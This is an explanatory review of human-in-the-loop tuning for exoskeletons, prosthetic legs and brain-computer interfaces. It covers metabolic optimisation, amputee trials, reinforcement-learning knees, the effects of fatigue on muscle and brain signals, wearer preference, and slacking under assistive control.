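In 2017, Zhang and colleagues made the method famous by using an evolution strategy to tune an ankle exoskeleton, which cut metabolic energy use by an average of 24% compared with wearing the exoskeleton while it applied no torque (turning force). Compared with walking without the exoskeleton, the saving was 14%, according to Monteiro, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Knee Exoskeleton Assistance*. Together the two figures imply that wearing the unpowered exoskeleton raised the energy used in walking by about 13%, which the tuned assistance had to offset before it saved anything.

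Franks, Bryan and colleagues (2021) reported the largest reduction, 50%, in *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*. Their exoskeleton assisted both whole legs, and an evolution strategy tuned all 22 parameters. The baseline was again wearing the device with its power off. The device put 13.5 kilograms on the body, and motors beside the treadmill powered it. All four participants were also co-authors, and each spent at least 50 hours in experiments.

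Portable devices save less energy. Monteiro and colleagues cite a 2022 ankle exoskeleton that cut metabolic cost by 17% compared with no device. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3.8-kilogram hip exoskeleton, tuned by asking wearers which of two settings they preferred, cut metabolic cost by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking.

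As in the cursor study, part of any improvement may come from the wearer adapting to the device. Slade and colleagues attribute the benefits to settings that work well across wearers, individual tuning and co-adaptation.

Wearers are also poor judges of these savings. Franks and colleagues cite evidence that people notice a change in metabolic cost only when it reaches about 20%. A device could therefore drift to a setting that makes its wearer use 10% more energy, and the wearer might not notice until the end of a long walk. Discomfort is easier to notice. In the same study, the algorithm often raised the ankle torque to the researchers' limit. Participants found that limit uncomfortable when the device also assisted other joints, and the researchers lowered it by a fifth.

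To make tuning practical outside a laboratory, Monteiro and colleagues replaced the breathing mask with motion sensors and a model that estimates metabolic cost every ten seconds. The estimates were off by 26% on average. The algorithm only has to rank the settings, so an error that is the same for all of them does no harm. However, the error could differ between settings, because the model used only the wearer's body mass index and the accelerations of the chest, wrist, waist and ankle. Two settings that produced the same movement would get the same estimate, even if one made the muscles work much harder. The researchers partly compensated by adding the force between leg and device to the score. In the one person who tried the full system, tuning cut metabolic cost by 5.9% compared with no device.

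A newer approach changes the control program itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models write the code for an arm exoskeleton, then revise it between trials using muscle recordings and the wearer's comments. After one revision, code from all four model families assisted effectively. Across three tasks, biceps activity fell by 29% and triceps activity by 35% compared with no exoskeleton.

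Only one person took part, and Ma and colleagues report that the programs adapted poorly to unexpected situations. Separate software limited the torque and how fast it could change, and was meant to cut the torque to zero after a fault. That is reasonable for an elbow, but a knee that went slack under the wearer's weight could cause a fall.

### Five people with a powered ankle

Welker and colleagues tried to repeat the exoskeleton success with people who had lost a leg below the knee. Five participants walked on a treadmill with a prosthetic foot driven by motors off to the side. The researchers tested five control schemes, including one modelled on muscle and tendon, one that corrected sideways balance, and two that timed the push-off much as the successful ankle exoskeleton had. An evolution strategy tuned each scheme to reduce the metabolic energy used in walking. The participants then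 walked with the tuned setting, with a generic one based mostly on earlier studies, and with their own prosthesis.

In the table, a minus sign means the tuned setting used less energy. The last column is calculated from the metabolic costs that Welker and colleagues report.

| Control scheme | Participant | Compared with generic setting | Compared with own prosthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heel stiffness | 1 | −3.5% | +11% |
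| Muscle and tendon model | 2 | +1.4% | +13% |
| Sideways balance | 3 | −1.2% | +7% |
| Sideways balance | 4 | +9.1% | +9% |
| Timed push-off, five parameters | 1 | −3.0% | +16% |
| Timed push-off, four parameters | 1 | +5.2% | −5% |
| Timed push-off, four parameters | 5 | +0.5% | +13% |
| Timed push-off, ten-minute trials | 2 | +7.2% | +25% |

The best gain was 3.5%, and the error in measuring metabolic energy use is usually 2% to 3%. In seven of the eight runs, people used less energy with their own passive foot. In the five-parameter run, the algorithm reduced the added push-off almost to zero, so the powered foot behaved like a spring.

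The run with ten-minute trials tested whether two minutes had been too short. In each generation, the researchers compared the estimate from the first two minutes with the average of the last two. The two measures agreed on the best of the eight settings in only half of the generations, although they always shared two of the top three. Random rankings would agree on the best setting one time in eight, so the short estimate is informative. But even with the longer trials, the final setting required 7.2% more energy than the generic one.

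Participant 1 also did a run that optimised comfort. He tried each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the one before, until he had directly compared all five settings in a generation. After six generations, he walked for five minutes, switching between three settings as he liked. He ranked the optimised setting last and called it "too passive". His favourite, which he called "just right", was the setting the search had started from. A judgement after 23 seconds may not predict what feels good after several minutes. In another session, he said that a setting he had helped to choose was comfortable at first but "didn't feel good later".

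### How many readings does a small gain need?

Measurement error alone could hide a modest benefit. Suppose each reading of metabolic cost has a standard deviation of 3%, and a researcher takes n independent readings at each of two settings. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

3% × √(2/n)

Each setting needs eight readings for a real difference of 3% to equal two standard errors. At six minutes a reading, comparing just two settings takes 96 minutes of walking, 48 for each. A difference of 24% would stand out after one reading of each setting.

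Welker and colleagues measured each tuned and generic setting twice in the final comparison. By the same calculation, a difference would have to reach 6% to stand out. Only the increases of 7.2% and 9.1% are that large, so none of the three reductions stands out.

Shorter readings don't necessarily save time. In the ten-minute run, the two-minute estimates typically differed from the later averages by 6%. If the standard deviation of a two-minute reading were also 6%, detecting a 3% difference between two settings would take 32 readings of each, or 128 minutes of walking in total.

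Noise also makes the best-scoring setting look better than it is. If eight settings were equally good and each reading had a standard deviation of 3%, the lowest reading would on average be 4.3% below the true value. An algorithm could therefore appear to make steady progress without improving anything, so a separate comparison after tuning is essential.

### Why did it fail for people with amputations?

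Welker and colleagues think their control schemes are unlikely to explain the small savings, since they tried several very different ones and some had helped people in earlier studies. That is a fairly strong argument against blaming a single badly designed scheme, though only one or two people tried each. They also contrast their savings with the 24% from the ankle exoskeleton, but that figure was measured against a device applying no torque, while most of their own generic settings already provided assistance. The different baselines can't fully explain the gap, because Slade and colleagues report that tuning improved the performance of the same laboratory ankle exoskeleton fourfold.

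Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Ten minutes is long for a trial but very short compared with the 3 to 26 years the participants had lived with an amputation. Lack of practice might explain why they did better with their own prosthetic foot, but it explains less well why a tuned setting did no better than a generic one, since both were unfamiliar.

Welker and colleagues also suggest that people with amputations, who fall more often, may favour stability and comfort over saving energy, and so settle into gaits that use about the same energy whatever the prosthesis does. The algorithm's search could strengthen this preference if bad settings force people to walk cautiously. People with amputations also can't feel or directly control the joint that the algorithm is adjusting, which could make it harder for them to learn from a good setting.

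A simpler possibility is that the wearer's effort differed by only a few per cent between settings, so the algorithm was mostly ranking noise. That would explain the failure without anything specific to amputation. Researchers could test this by measuring three or four very different settings many times each in the same person. If effort were nearly equal across them, a better algorithm would be unlikely to reduce it much.

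Welker and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few participants. The failure may not be general, since the 2024 review by Slade and colleagues, which shares an author with the case series, lists prosthetic legs tuned for metabolic cost among the method's successes.

### A robotic knee that learns from its own motion

A group at North Carolina State University, the University of North Carolina and Arizona State University avoided breathing measurements by having a prosthetic knee learn from how it moved. In each of four phases of a stride, the knee's motor acts like a spring and a damper:

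torque = stiffness × (knee angle − resting angle) + damping × knee speed

Three parameters in each of four phases make 12. A clinician usually adjusts a handful of them by hand, which can take hours.

The group used reinforcement learning. Every few strides, the software compares the knee's peak angle and the length of each phase with targets, then changes the parameters for that phase. Over many strides, it learns which changes reduce which errors. The result is a reusable rule for making corrections, whereas an ordinary optimiser searches for one good setting. In the first study, tuning went better when a new session started with the rule already learned for the same person.

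That study had two participants, one with an amputation and one without. NC State's *Reinforcement Learning Expedites 'Tuning' of Robotic Prosthetics* reports that the knee started with random parameters and reached its target after an average of 300 strides, or about 10 minutes on a treadmill. It could learn this quickly because its sensors gave a reading with every stride. At two seconds a stride, the knee collects 60 readings in the two minutes needed for one short estimate of metabolic energy use.

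The target was normal knee motion, so it had the same limitation as the target for Herr and Wilkenfeld's much simpler knee. Helen Huang, one of the study's leaders, acknowledged that the group had not considered gait symmetry or the wearer's preference.

The group also argued in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Robotic Knee with Human in the Loop* (2020) that exoskeleton optimisers might not suit prostheses, because researchers had demonstrated them on at most five parameters. That limit no longer held a year later, when Franks and colleagues optimised 22, but they needed participants who could spend days on a treadmill.

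In later work, the group replaced the fixed target with the motion of the wearer's other knee. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Impedance Control of a Robotic Prosthesis*, tested this with two able-bodied people, who wore the prosthesis on a bent-knee adapter, and one person with an above-knee amputation. The software averaged the intact knee's motion over ten measurements and changed the target only when the peak angle had shifted by more than 1.5 degrees, so that one unusual stride wouldn't alter it. Tuning ended when the errors stayed within 2 degrees and 3% of the phase's duration for eight of ten consecutive updates, as they eventually did for all three people.

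Copying the intact leg adapts the target to the wearer, but the intact leg also changes its motion to suit the prosthesis, so the problem of co-adaptation returns. The error is zero whenever the two knees match, even if the gait is poor. If someone bends the intact knee less because they don't trust the prosthesis, the prosthesis will learn to bend less too.

Fylstra, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, returned to the normal-knee target with a larger group of seven people without amputations and four with. Peak angles had been easier to tune than timing, because the wearer decides when the foot lands and lifts. The researchers therefore showed participants how long they were standing on the prosthesis and asked them to match a goal. This shortened tuning for people without amputations but not for those with them. The groups were small, but the difference fits Welker's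 suggestion that people with amputations may respond to tuning differently. It is also a reason not to predict prosthesis users' tuning time from tests on able-bodied volunteers with adapters.

All the participants stood on the prosthesis for longer while the display was on and just after it went off. After a ten-minute rest, the parameters tuned with the display helped only a few of them keep the longer stance and a more even gait.

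All of these knee tests took place on treadmills. Wu's participants had practised for about five hours, wore a harness to catch them if they fell, and used a knee with limits on how far its motion could deviate from the target. The group would like the knee to keep tuning itself in everyday use, but Huang warned that control errors there "might lead to stumbling and falls" and said that more testing was needed to show it was safe. A knee used at home would have to start from a setting already tested on that wearer, rather than from random parameters, and change it in small steps, so it would probably need far longer than ten minutes to learn.

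## What changes when the wearer is tired, in pain or distracted?

A knee that tunes itself slowly at home will collect much of its data while the wearer is tired, sore or distracted. Fatigue changes the muscle and brain signals that a device interprets as commands. It may also change how the wearer judges the device, and therefore any ratings or corrections the device learns from.

### What fatigue does to a muscle signal

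As a muscle tires, each fibre produces less force, so the nervous system has to activate more fibres to hold the same grip. EMG amplitude therefore tends to rise. Electrical impulses also travel more slowly along tired fibres, which shifts the signal towards lower frequencies. Both changes alter the features that many classifiers rely on.

The size of the change varies a lot. *Effect of Muscle Fatigue on Surface Electromyography-Based Hand Grasp Force Estimation* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) cites a laboratory study in which one measure of amplitude almost doubled, but notes that some studies have reached opposite conclusions about such measures.

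Díaz-Amador and Mendoza-Reyes (2019), in *Towards the reduction of the effects of muscle fatigue on myoelectric control*, measured how muscle fatigue affects a classifier. Six able-bodied people repeated seven hand and wrist movements, holding each for 3 seconds, then 10, then 30, with two seconds of rest in between. The researchers treated the 10-second recordings as moderate fatigue and the 30-second ones as full fatigue. The table gives the share of wrong classifications.

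| Training data | Rested | Moderately tired | Tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested muscles only | 7% | 21% | 39% |
| All three states together | 8.7% | 9.3% | 11.9% |
| A separate classifier for each state | 7% | 9.3% | 11.1% |

Some of the rise in the first row may come from the task, since people may grip differently when they hold for 30 seconds than when they hold for three.

A companion study, *Reducing the effects of muscle fatigue on upper limb myoelectric control* (Díaz-Amador, Mendoza-Reyes and Cárdenas-Barreras, 2019), tested a classifier that kept retraining on its newest correct results while retaining a tenth of its original data. In the able-bodied group, accuracy fell from over 90% to under 58% without retraining, but stayed higher and steadier with it. Recordings from three amputees who had reported fatigue showed a similar trend, though at lower accuracy. However, someone had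 to decide which trials were fit to learn from, which the researchers say would make the method hard to use in practice. Without that supervision, the classifier would again have to learn from pseudo-labels.

Fatigue also affected live control in Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), *A low-cost and portable wrist exoskeleton using EEG-sEMG combined strategy*. Eight people controlled a wrist exoskeleton with gestures, then exercised with a dumbbell and a hand grip until they were exhausted, rested for 20 seconds and tried again. The success rate fell from 95% to 82% for making a fist and from 89% to 80% for opening the hand, but by only two percentage points for each of the two wrist movements. Seven of the eight said they could no longer do the movements properly, so in some of the failed attempts the classifier may have correctly read a poorly made gesture.

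Fatigue from lighter use reduces accuracy less. *Deep Learning for Electromyographic Hand Gesture Signal Classification Using Transfer Learning*, a 2018 paper, found no apparent loss of accuracy from fatigue in eight people over five minutes.

### A weak grip the next morning

A device that adapts correctly to fatigue can be wrong once the wearer has rested. Suppose a prosthetic hand sets its grip force in newtons by multiplying the EMG amplitude by a gain of 20. When the wearer is rested, an ordinary grip has an amplitude of 1, so the hand squeezes with 20 newtons. By evening, the same intended grip produces an amplitude of 1.3, and the force rises to 26 newtons. The device lowers its gain to 15.4, which brings the force back to 20. If the gain is still 15.4 after the wearer has rested and the amplitude has returned to 1, the hand squeezes with only 15.4 newtons.

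The next morning the amplitude is 1 again, and the hand squeezes with 15.4 newtons, about 77% of what the wearer intends. A glass that needs 17 newtons of grip slips. The wearer can compensate by contracting 30% harder, but may tire earlier in the day. If each update moves the gain a tenth of the remaining distance back to 20, the shortfall drops below 5% after 15 updates.

Each evening's update was right at the time, but the device saved a temporary change as if it were permanent. Restoring the previous morning's gain each day would also erase any lasting changes. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of Exercise on the Inter-Session Accuracy of sEMG-Based Hand Gesture Recognition* that fatigue passes with rest, while the effects of exercise last. Six of their participants did half an hour of arm strength training a day between two recordings about a week apart. A classifier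 trained on the first recording lost 13.5% of its accuracy on the second, compared with 2.9% for six people who did no training.

The 30% rise in this example is an assumption, and it may not apply to someone with an amputation, who has no hand to hold a steady force with.

### Distraction and mental fatigue in brain-computer interfaces

Researchers usually test brain-computer interfaces on people who give the task their full attention, which is unrealistic for someone steering a wheelchair through a crowd. In Haridharan, Dhanasekar and Nageswaran (2026), *Cognitive load gating system in motor imagery BCIs*, 13 beginners imagined moving their left or right hand, first on its own and then while doing mental arithmetic. The decoder's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was reliably above chance for only three people without the arithmetic and one with it.

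The arithmetic may not explain the whole drop. The combined task always came last, and the decoder had trained on the earlier block, so drift or tiredness could also have contributed. Harder sums did not significantly reduce accuracy.

The researchers then used the recordings to test a gate that withheld a command when the EEG suggested that the decoder was unreliable. With a quarter of the commands withheld, the average number of left-hand commands misread as right fell from 13 to 9 out of 40 trials, and right-hand commands misread as left fell from 8 to 5.6. Withholding a quarter at random would have left about 9.8 and 6 errors, and only the left-hand result was significantly better than that. About 49% of the commands that got through were still wrong. Such a gate might help more with a decoder that already worked well.

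Results on mental fatigue conflict. In Myrden and Chau (2015), *Effects of user mental state on EEG-BCI performance*, 12 people used EEG to play a maze game and regularly reported how they felt. Their control was 7% worse than average when they reported low fatigue and 7% better when they reported moderate frustration. Haridharan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that fatigue reduces accuracy, but the low-fatigue result suggests the opposite. People may have been least tired at the start, before they had warmed up, and the link with fatigue only approached statistical significance.

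*Application of a single-flicker online SSVEP BCI for spatial navigation* tested an interface based on the brain's response to a flickering light and found no increase in lost games towards the end of a session. In *Exploring Fatigue Effects on Performance Variation of Intensive Brain–Computer Interface Practice*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2021) wrote that the effect of fatigue on live control was still unclear, partly because people who can see the result may adjust to it.

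### Pain, spasticity and medication

The evidence on pain comes mainly from wearers' reports. For *User experience of controlling the DEKA Arm with EMG pattern recognition*, Resnik, Acluche and Klinger (2018) interviewed 12 people with arm amputations who had tried a motorised arm with Coapt's controller, some for up to 12 weeks at home. Three said that pain, numbness or discomfort in the residual limb limited or prevented their wearing the arm. The study did not measure whether pain changed their EMG signals.

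Pain could also bias a learning device by leaving gaps in its data. If wearers take the arm off when it hurts, the device learns only from their better hours, and its records will make their experience look better than it was. Breaks in use can also affect the wearer's skill. One woman said putting the arm back on after a gap was "like starting fresh again".

Spasticity, an involuntary tightening of muscles that often follows a stroke or spinal injury, could produce EMG that a device misclassifies as a command. A muscle relaxant could weaken the signal for some hours after each dose. None of the fatigue experiments above measured either effect. Yang's exoskeleton is meant for people recovering from a stroke, but the volunteers who tested it were healthy and in their twenties.

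### Can a tired wearer judge the device fairly?

Suppose a wearer rates the comfort of different settings out of 10, and fatigue lowers each rating by half a point more than the one before. Without fatigue, setting B would score one point higher than setting A. But the wearer tries A first and B fourth, when fatigue lowers the rating by 1.5 points. B therefore scores half a point below A, and the device keeps the less comfortable setting.

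Trying the settings in the order A, B, B, A would solve this problem, because a steady decline would then lower both settings' average ratings equally. It would not help if fatigue changed which setting the wearer preferred. Someone with tired legs in the evening may want a stiffer knee that would feel clumsy in the morning. The rating they give is accurate for the evening, but the device should not use it to choose the morning setting.

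This effect on judgement is mostly an inference. Seven of Yang's eight participants didn't want to continue once they were tired, but the researchers didn't ask them to rate the same setting when rested and when tired. The man in Welker's study who found a prosthetic setting comfortable at first and unpleasant later may have been getting tired, or may have needed longer to notice a real fault.

### How errors and fatigue can feed each other

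Some of the people Resnik and colleagues interviewed described a vicious circle. One man said that after a couple of hours the arm "would not operate the way I wanted it to", so he contracted his muscles harder, which tired him more. A device that learns could make this worse by training on the signals from tired muscles and then making more errors.

Researchers have measured several of the steps separately. In *Real-time robustness evaluation of regression based myoelectric control against arm position change*, muscular effort was the only measure that changed significantly when people moved their arm to a new position. They kept control by contracting harder, and the researchers inferred that this could cause fatigue in long-term use. Ordinary gripping shows that greater effort brings fatigue sooner. Wang's volunteers alternated between a steady grip and a maximum squeeze until they could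 no longer reach the steady level. They lasted about 300 seconds when the steady grip was half their maximum force, and about 50 seconds when it was 70%. The classifier experiments show that fatigue causes errors.

The step from fatigue to worse training has the least evidence. One of Resnik's participants kept adding new calibrations to the controller and found that control got worse as he tired. He suspected that fatigue was making his muscle patterns harder to tell apart, but he also blamed the weight of the arm and could not say how much each contributed. None of these studies followed the same person through the whole cycle with a device that updated itself.

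The circle isn't inevitable. Another participant recalibrated when her residual limb got tired and said that fatigue "was never really a problem". However, a calibration made with tired muscles might fit less well the next morning, as in the grip example.

### Adapting to a tired wearer

Separate classifiers gave the lowest error rates in the fatigue experiment, but the device has to select the right one. If it mistakes tired muscles for rested ones more than 3% of the time and uses the rested classifier, with its 39% error rate, the tired wearer would be better off with the single classifier trained on all three states.

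It isn't clear that fatigue detectors are that good. Yang and colleagues built one that identified fatigue from forearm EMG with up to 96% accuracy. For three shoulder and elbow movements in a public dataset, the best results ranged from about 72% to 93%. The researchers trained and tested the detector on interleaved pieces of the same recordings, so it would probably do worse on a new wearer.

Yang and colleagues planned for the exoskeleton to switch from EMG to EEG when the wearer's muscles tired. The EEG decoder was about 80% accurate when its eight-second windows did not overlap, but it could only distinguish moving from keeping still, so it would replace four gestures with a single command. They left tests of the complete system to later work.

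Measuring fatigue more directly can help. Wang and colleagues estimated grip force from the EMG of ten healthy people. Amplitude alone explained 91% of the variation in force. Adding a frequency-based sign of fatigue raised this to 93%, and adding the loss of maximum grip strength raised it to 96%. But measuring that loss required people to squeeze as hard as they could repeatedly, which is itself tiring and is impossible with a missing hand.

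Updating more slowly late in the day needs no detector, but it corrects less of the evening error. In the grip example, suppose the device makes five updates in the evening. If each update moves the gain a tenth of the way to its new target, the evening grip is still 18% too strong after the fifth, and the next morning the wearer gets 91% of the intended force. If each moves it a fiftieth of the way, the evening grip is 27% too strong and the morning grip has 98% of the intended force. A designer could avoid this trade-off by storing a lasting gain that changes only when the wearer is rested and a temporary correction that expires overnight. None of these experiments tested either approach.

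Mixing old data into each update, as the home speech implant did, can also help. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) found that this made updates more stable when new data were scarce, though it did not test fatigue separately.

A stricter rule for when to update can also help. Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues (2022), in *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training*, trained a man with a nerve disease to race a virtual car using EEG. They considered recalibrating his decoder only if at least two of three things happened: his brain patterns changed, accuracy fell below 75%, or he reported difficulty. He improved with few recalibrations and won gold at two international competitions. But one tiring evening could easily cause both low accuracy and reported difficulty, so a home device with this rule should probably also wait to see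 whether the problem persists after a night's sleep.

Shorter sessions would reduce the fatigue itself. Xia and colleagues report that long tuning sessions make more people drop out, and they cite a method that saves measurement time by using a model of the muscles and skeleton to estimate metabolic energy use during walking. Several of Resnik's participants also found calibration tiring because they had to brace the heavy arm while it moved through every action, and one man sometimes repeated the routine six or seven times in a row. Calibrating with a virtual arm on a screen would avoid that movement, but participants could do this only in the laboratory with a staff member's help.

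## Whose judgement counts when comfort, effort, stability and recovery disagree?

Even a rested, attentive wearer can give a device conflicting feedback. Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke wears a leg exoskeleton. On the way to the shops, she wants it to do as much of the work as possible. On the stairs, she wants it to be firm and predictable, even if she has to work harder. She also hopes to walk without it next year, so she needs to exercise her muscles hard now. She can report each of these wishes accurately, but an exoskeleton that combines them into a single score has to give up some of one to get more of another.

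### Letting the wearer choose the knee's target

A later study of the North Carolina robotic knee, *A Novel Framework to Facilitate User Preferred Tuning* (Alili, Nalam and colleagues, 2023), let wearers choose the target motion themselves. A screen showed the knee's angle over one stride as a curve with four points, which the wearer raised or lowered with a remote control. The learning software then adjusted the motor's 12 parameters until the knee followed the new curve. This took about two and a half minutes of walking on average.

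Ten people took part, five of them with above-knee amputations. On the first day, they walked with each point at its normal position, 3 degrees above it and 3 degrees below it, and said which they preferred. On the second day, the researchers combined these choices into one profile and let each person adjust it. They also made an "opposite" profile that mirrored the person's choices around the normal curve. Each person then compared the profiles in pairs, walking for 45 seconds with each, without knowing which was which.

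None of the ten had chosen the normal profile. In the blinded comparisons, they picked their own profile over the normal one 89% of the time, and over the opposite one almost every time. The blinding was imperfect. People correctly identified their own profile 74% of the time, so they may have been sticking to an earlier decision. But Alili notes in the doctoral thesis that includes the study, *Wearable Robotic Solutions for Enhanced Mobility and Balance*, that people tended to favour their own profile even when they failed to recognise it.

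The researchers found no significant differences between the three profiles in how evenly the participants with amputations stepped, how long they spent on each leg, or one measure of forward stability. Yet some participants said they had chosen their preferred profile for its stability and lack of wobble. Alili suggests that people can sense instability that the measure misses. With only five people, the study could also have missed a real difference. Or the participants may have felt steadier without being steadier, and on a staircase that misplaced confidence could lead to a fall.

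The experiment also provides little evidence about whether preferences last, because all the comparisons took place on one day. The man in Welker's comfort run changed his mind about a setting after walking with it for longer.

### Tuning an exoskeleton by feel

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave wearers direct control of the device's settings. Eleven healthy young adults with no experience of exoskeletons walked on a treadmill with motors at their hips. They used a thumbstick to adjust four timings that set when in the stride the motors pushed the thigh backwards and forwards. They stopped when they felt they had found their preferred setting, which took 11 minutes on average. Most tried between 16 and 36 settings, but one person tried 111.

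With the chosen settings, walking took 16.6% less energy than when the motors applied no torque. The researchers estimate a saving of 13.1% compared with wearing no exoskeleton. Other hip exoskeletons have achieved similar savings with slower tuning methods based on breathing measurements.

This is weaker evidence for preference than it seems, because the researchers had told participants to look for a preferred setting that reduced walking effort. They also didn't have anyone walk with a standard setting for comparison. When the researchers moved one timing at a time by up to 8% of the stride, the energy saving did not change significantly, but people's preferred timings differed by as much as 22.5% of the stride. Many settings may therefore have saved about the same amount of energy, and people may have chosen between them for other reasons, such as comfort. If so, a designer could follow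 the wearer's preference within that range and still save almost as much energy.

Schäfer and colleagues did not ask anyone to tune the hip exoskeleton twice, so the evidence that such choices are repeatable comes from an earlier ankle exoskeleton study they cite. In that study, people who did not know the settings reliably found the same preference again. Participants in the hip study all started from the same setting and often explored only part of the range, so some may have missed a setting they would have preferred.

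Participants also felt less in control of the exoskeleton's movements with the assistance they had just chosen. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, their average sense of control was 0.80 when the motors applied no torque and 0.49 with the chosen setting, even though that setting made walking easier. This was their first session, and more practice might close some of the gap.

### How a helpful robot can end up doing the work

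Lower effort is usually a benefit in an exoskeleton worn to get around, but rehabilitation often aims for the opposite. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2021) describes the goal as giving patients the least help they need to complete a task while getting as much muscular effort from them as possible. A drop in muscle activity could therefore count as success for a mobility exoskeleton and failure for a rehabilitation one.

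Patients tend to do less when a robot helps. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, calls this slacking and defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. Patients don't decide to do it. The nervous system appears to keep both error and effort low, so effort falls when the robot removes the error.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, describe the person's side of this with a simple rule for each step:

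next muscle force = f × current muscle force + g × current error

Here g is how strongly the person responds to an error, and f is a forgetting factor below 1. In earlier experiments, f averaged 0.76, so about a quarter of the force fades with each error-free step.

They then designed a robot to minimise a similar combination:

robot's cost = error² + w × (robot's force)²

The weight w sets how heavily the robot's help is penalised. The controller that minimises this cost has almost the same form as the person's rule, including its own forgetting factor. Such controllers are called assist-as-needed, because their help fades unless errors bring it back.

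A simplified calculation shows why the two forgetting factors matter. Suppose the person and the robot respond equally strongly to the same error, and together they have to counter a constant load. Each side's force settles when the amount it forgets equals the amount the error adds:

(1 − f) × force = g × error

The side that forgets more slowly therefore carries more of the load. With the person's factor at 0.76, the shares are as follows.

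| Robot's forgetting factor | Robot's share of the work | Person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.76 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 (never forgets) | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the robot keeps adding force until no error remains, and the person's force then fades to nothing.

Emken and colleagues tested this on ten people without impairments, who walked on a treadmill while a robot pushed one lower leg upwards during each swing. The push acted as an artificial impairment, and the robot could help by cancelling some of it. The researchers then switched the push off without warning to see whether people had learned to counter it themselves. Someone who had learned would keep pressing down and step too low, an error called an after-effect.

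With a robot forgetting factor of about 0.4 (calculated from the researchers' reported values), the help shrank but never reached zero, because the robot was reacting to ordinary variation in step height. When the researchers made it ignore errors within each person's normal range, the help faded completely, and the after-effects were about as large as when people had learned without help.

Four of the participants also tried a robot with a factor of 0.90, so it forgot more slowly than the average person. It eventually cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and the after-effects disappeared. A wearer judging by ease and accuracy would have had little reason to complain, even though the robot had prevented the learning it was meant to support.

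The experiment covered a few hundred steps by healthy people, and Emken and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same equations apply to recovery from a stroke, which takes months. They also acknowledge that people learn more slowly with assistance than without it, so the main justification for assistance is that large errors can be dangerous or discouraging.

### Does slacking hold patients back?

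Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy clearly did worse than the treatment it was compared with. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a robot that guides the legs on a treadmill, and did not actively address slacking. In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive. Both results are what we would expect from slacking, but neither trial separated its effect from the effects of other differences between the treatments.

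*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Casadio and Sanguineti, who fitted a learning model with a slacking term to data from a clinical study. Patients who slacked more improved less on a standard score of movement impairment. This correlation may not be causal, because patients with more severe injuries might both slack more and recover less.

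Wearers also don't always slack. In *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* (2013), neither stroke survivors nor healthy people came to rely on a robot that helped them lift the foot. The researchers think the stroke survivors kept working because a display showed their performance after every step. The healthy group mostly had no display, but they received help for at most 50 steps in a row, which may have been too few for reliance to develop. If the display explains the stroke survivors' result, a device could discourage slacking by showing wearers how much of the work they are doing.

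### What the brain learns from a helpful decoder

A decoder that adapts to the wearer also removes errors that the brain would otherwise learn from. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews experiments, many of them in animals, in which the brain adjusted to a fixed decoder. Over several days of practice, the neurons the decoder was reading began to behave differently from their immediate neighbours, which means the brain had, in effect, identified the neurons responsible for the errors.

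People and animals adapt to a decoder within tens to hundreds of trials if they can compensate by aiming in a different direction, but they need days of training if the decoder requires their neurons to work together in new combinations.

Rajeswaran, Payeur and colleagues (2024), in *Assistive sensory-motor perturbations influence learned neural representations*, analysed recordings from monkeys that practised for days with a decoder that adapted to improve or maintain their performance. Information about the task became concentrated in fewer neurons, which did not happen with fixed decoders. Results from a neural network model suggest that the decoder's adaptation contributed to the change.

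It isn't clear whether this is bad for the wearer. A skill that depends on few neurons might be easier to lose when an electrode shifts, but the study did not test that. Someone with permanent paralysis may care much more about controlling the cursor today than about how widely the brain distributes the skill. The concern is greater when a person uses a brain-computer interface for rehabilitation, because the treatment is meant to change the brain.

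### When the device changes the judge

A device could try to resolve the conflict between effort and accuracy by estimating how much each matters to the wearer. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, built a wrist exoskeleton that does this. It treats the interaction as a game in which the person and the robot each minimise their own cost. The person's cost combines tracking error and effort, and the software continually adjusts its estimate of the weight on error to fit the person's recent movements. The robot's cost is roughly

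tracking error + (1 − s) × (robot's effort) + s × (person's effort)

The researchers set the level of assistance, s, between 0 and 1. At 1, the robot is programmed to reduce the person's effort as much as possible.

Thirty healthy young adults used the exoskeleton to follow a moving target while the device carried a one-kilogram load. When ten of them were told to relax and did so, the estimated weight on error fell close to zero, as it should have. The other 20 did repeated trials with s at 0.5, and the estimate usually settled within about 20 seconds. About 74% of the variation in the settled values came from differences between people and 26% from changes within the same person, which suggests that the estimate captures something specific to each person.

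However, the estimate also changed with the robot's behaviour. As the researchers raised s, people applied less force and their estimated weight on error fell. Their position errors hardly changed, because the robot compensated. People who cared more about accuracy than others at one setting below 1 tended to do so at all settings below 1. At 1 this ranking no longer held, and people behaved more alike.

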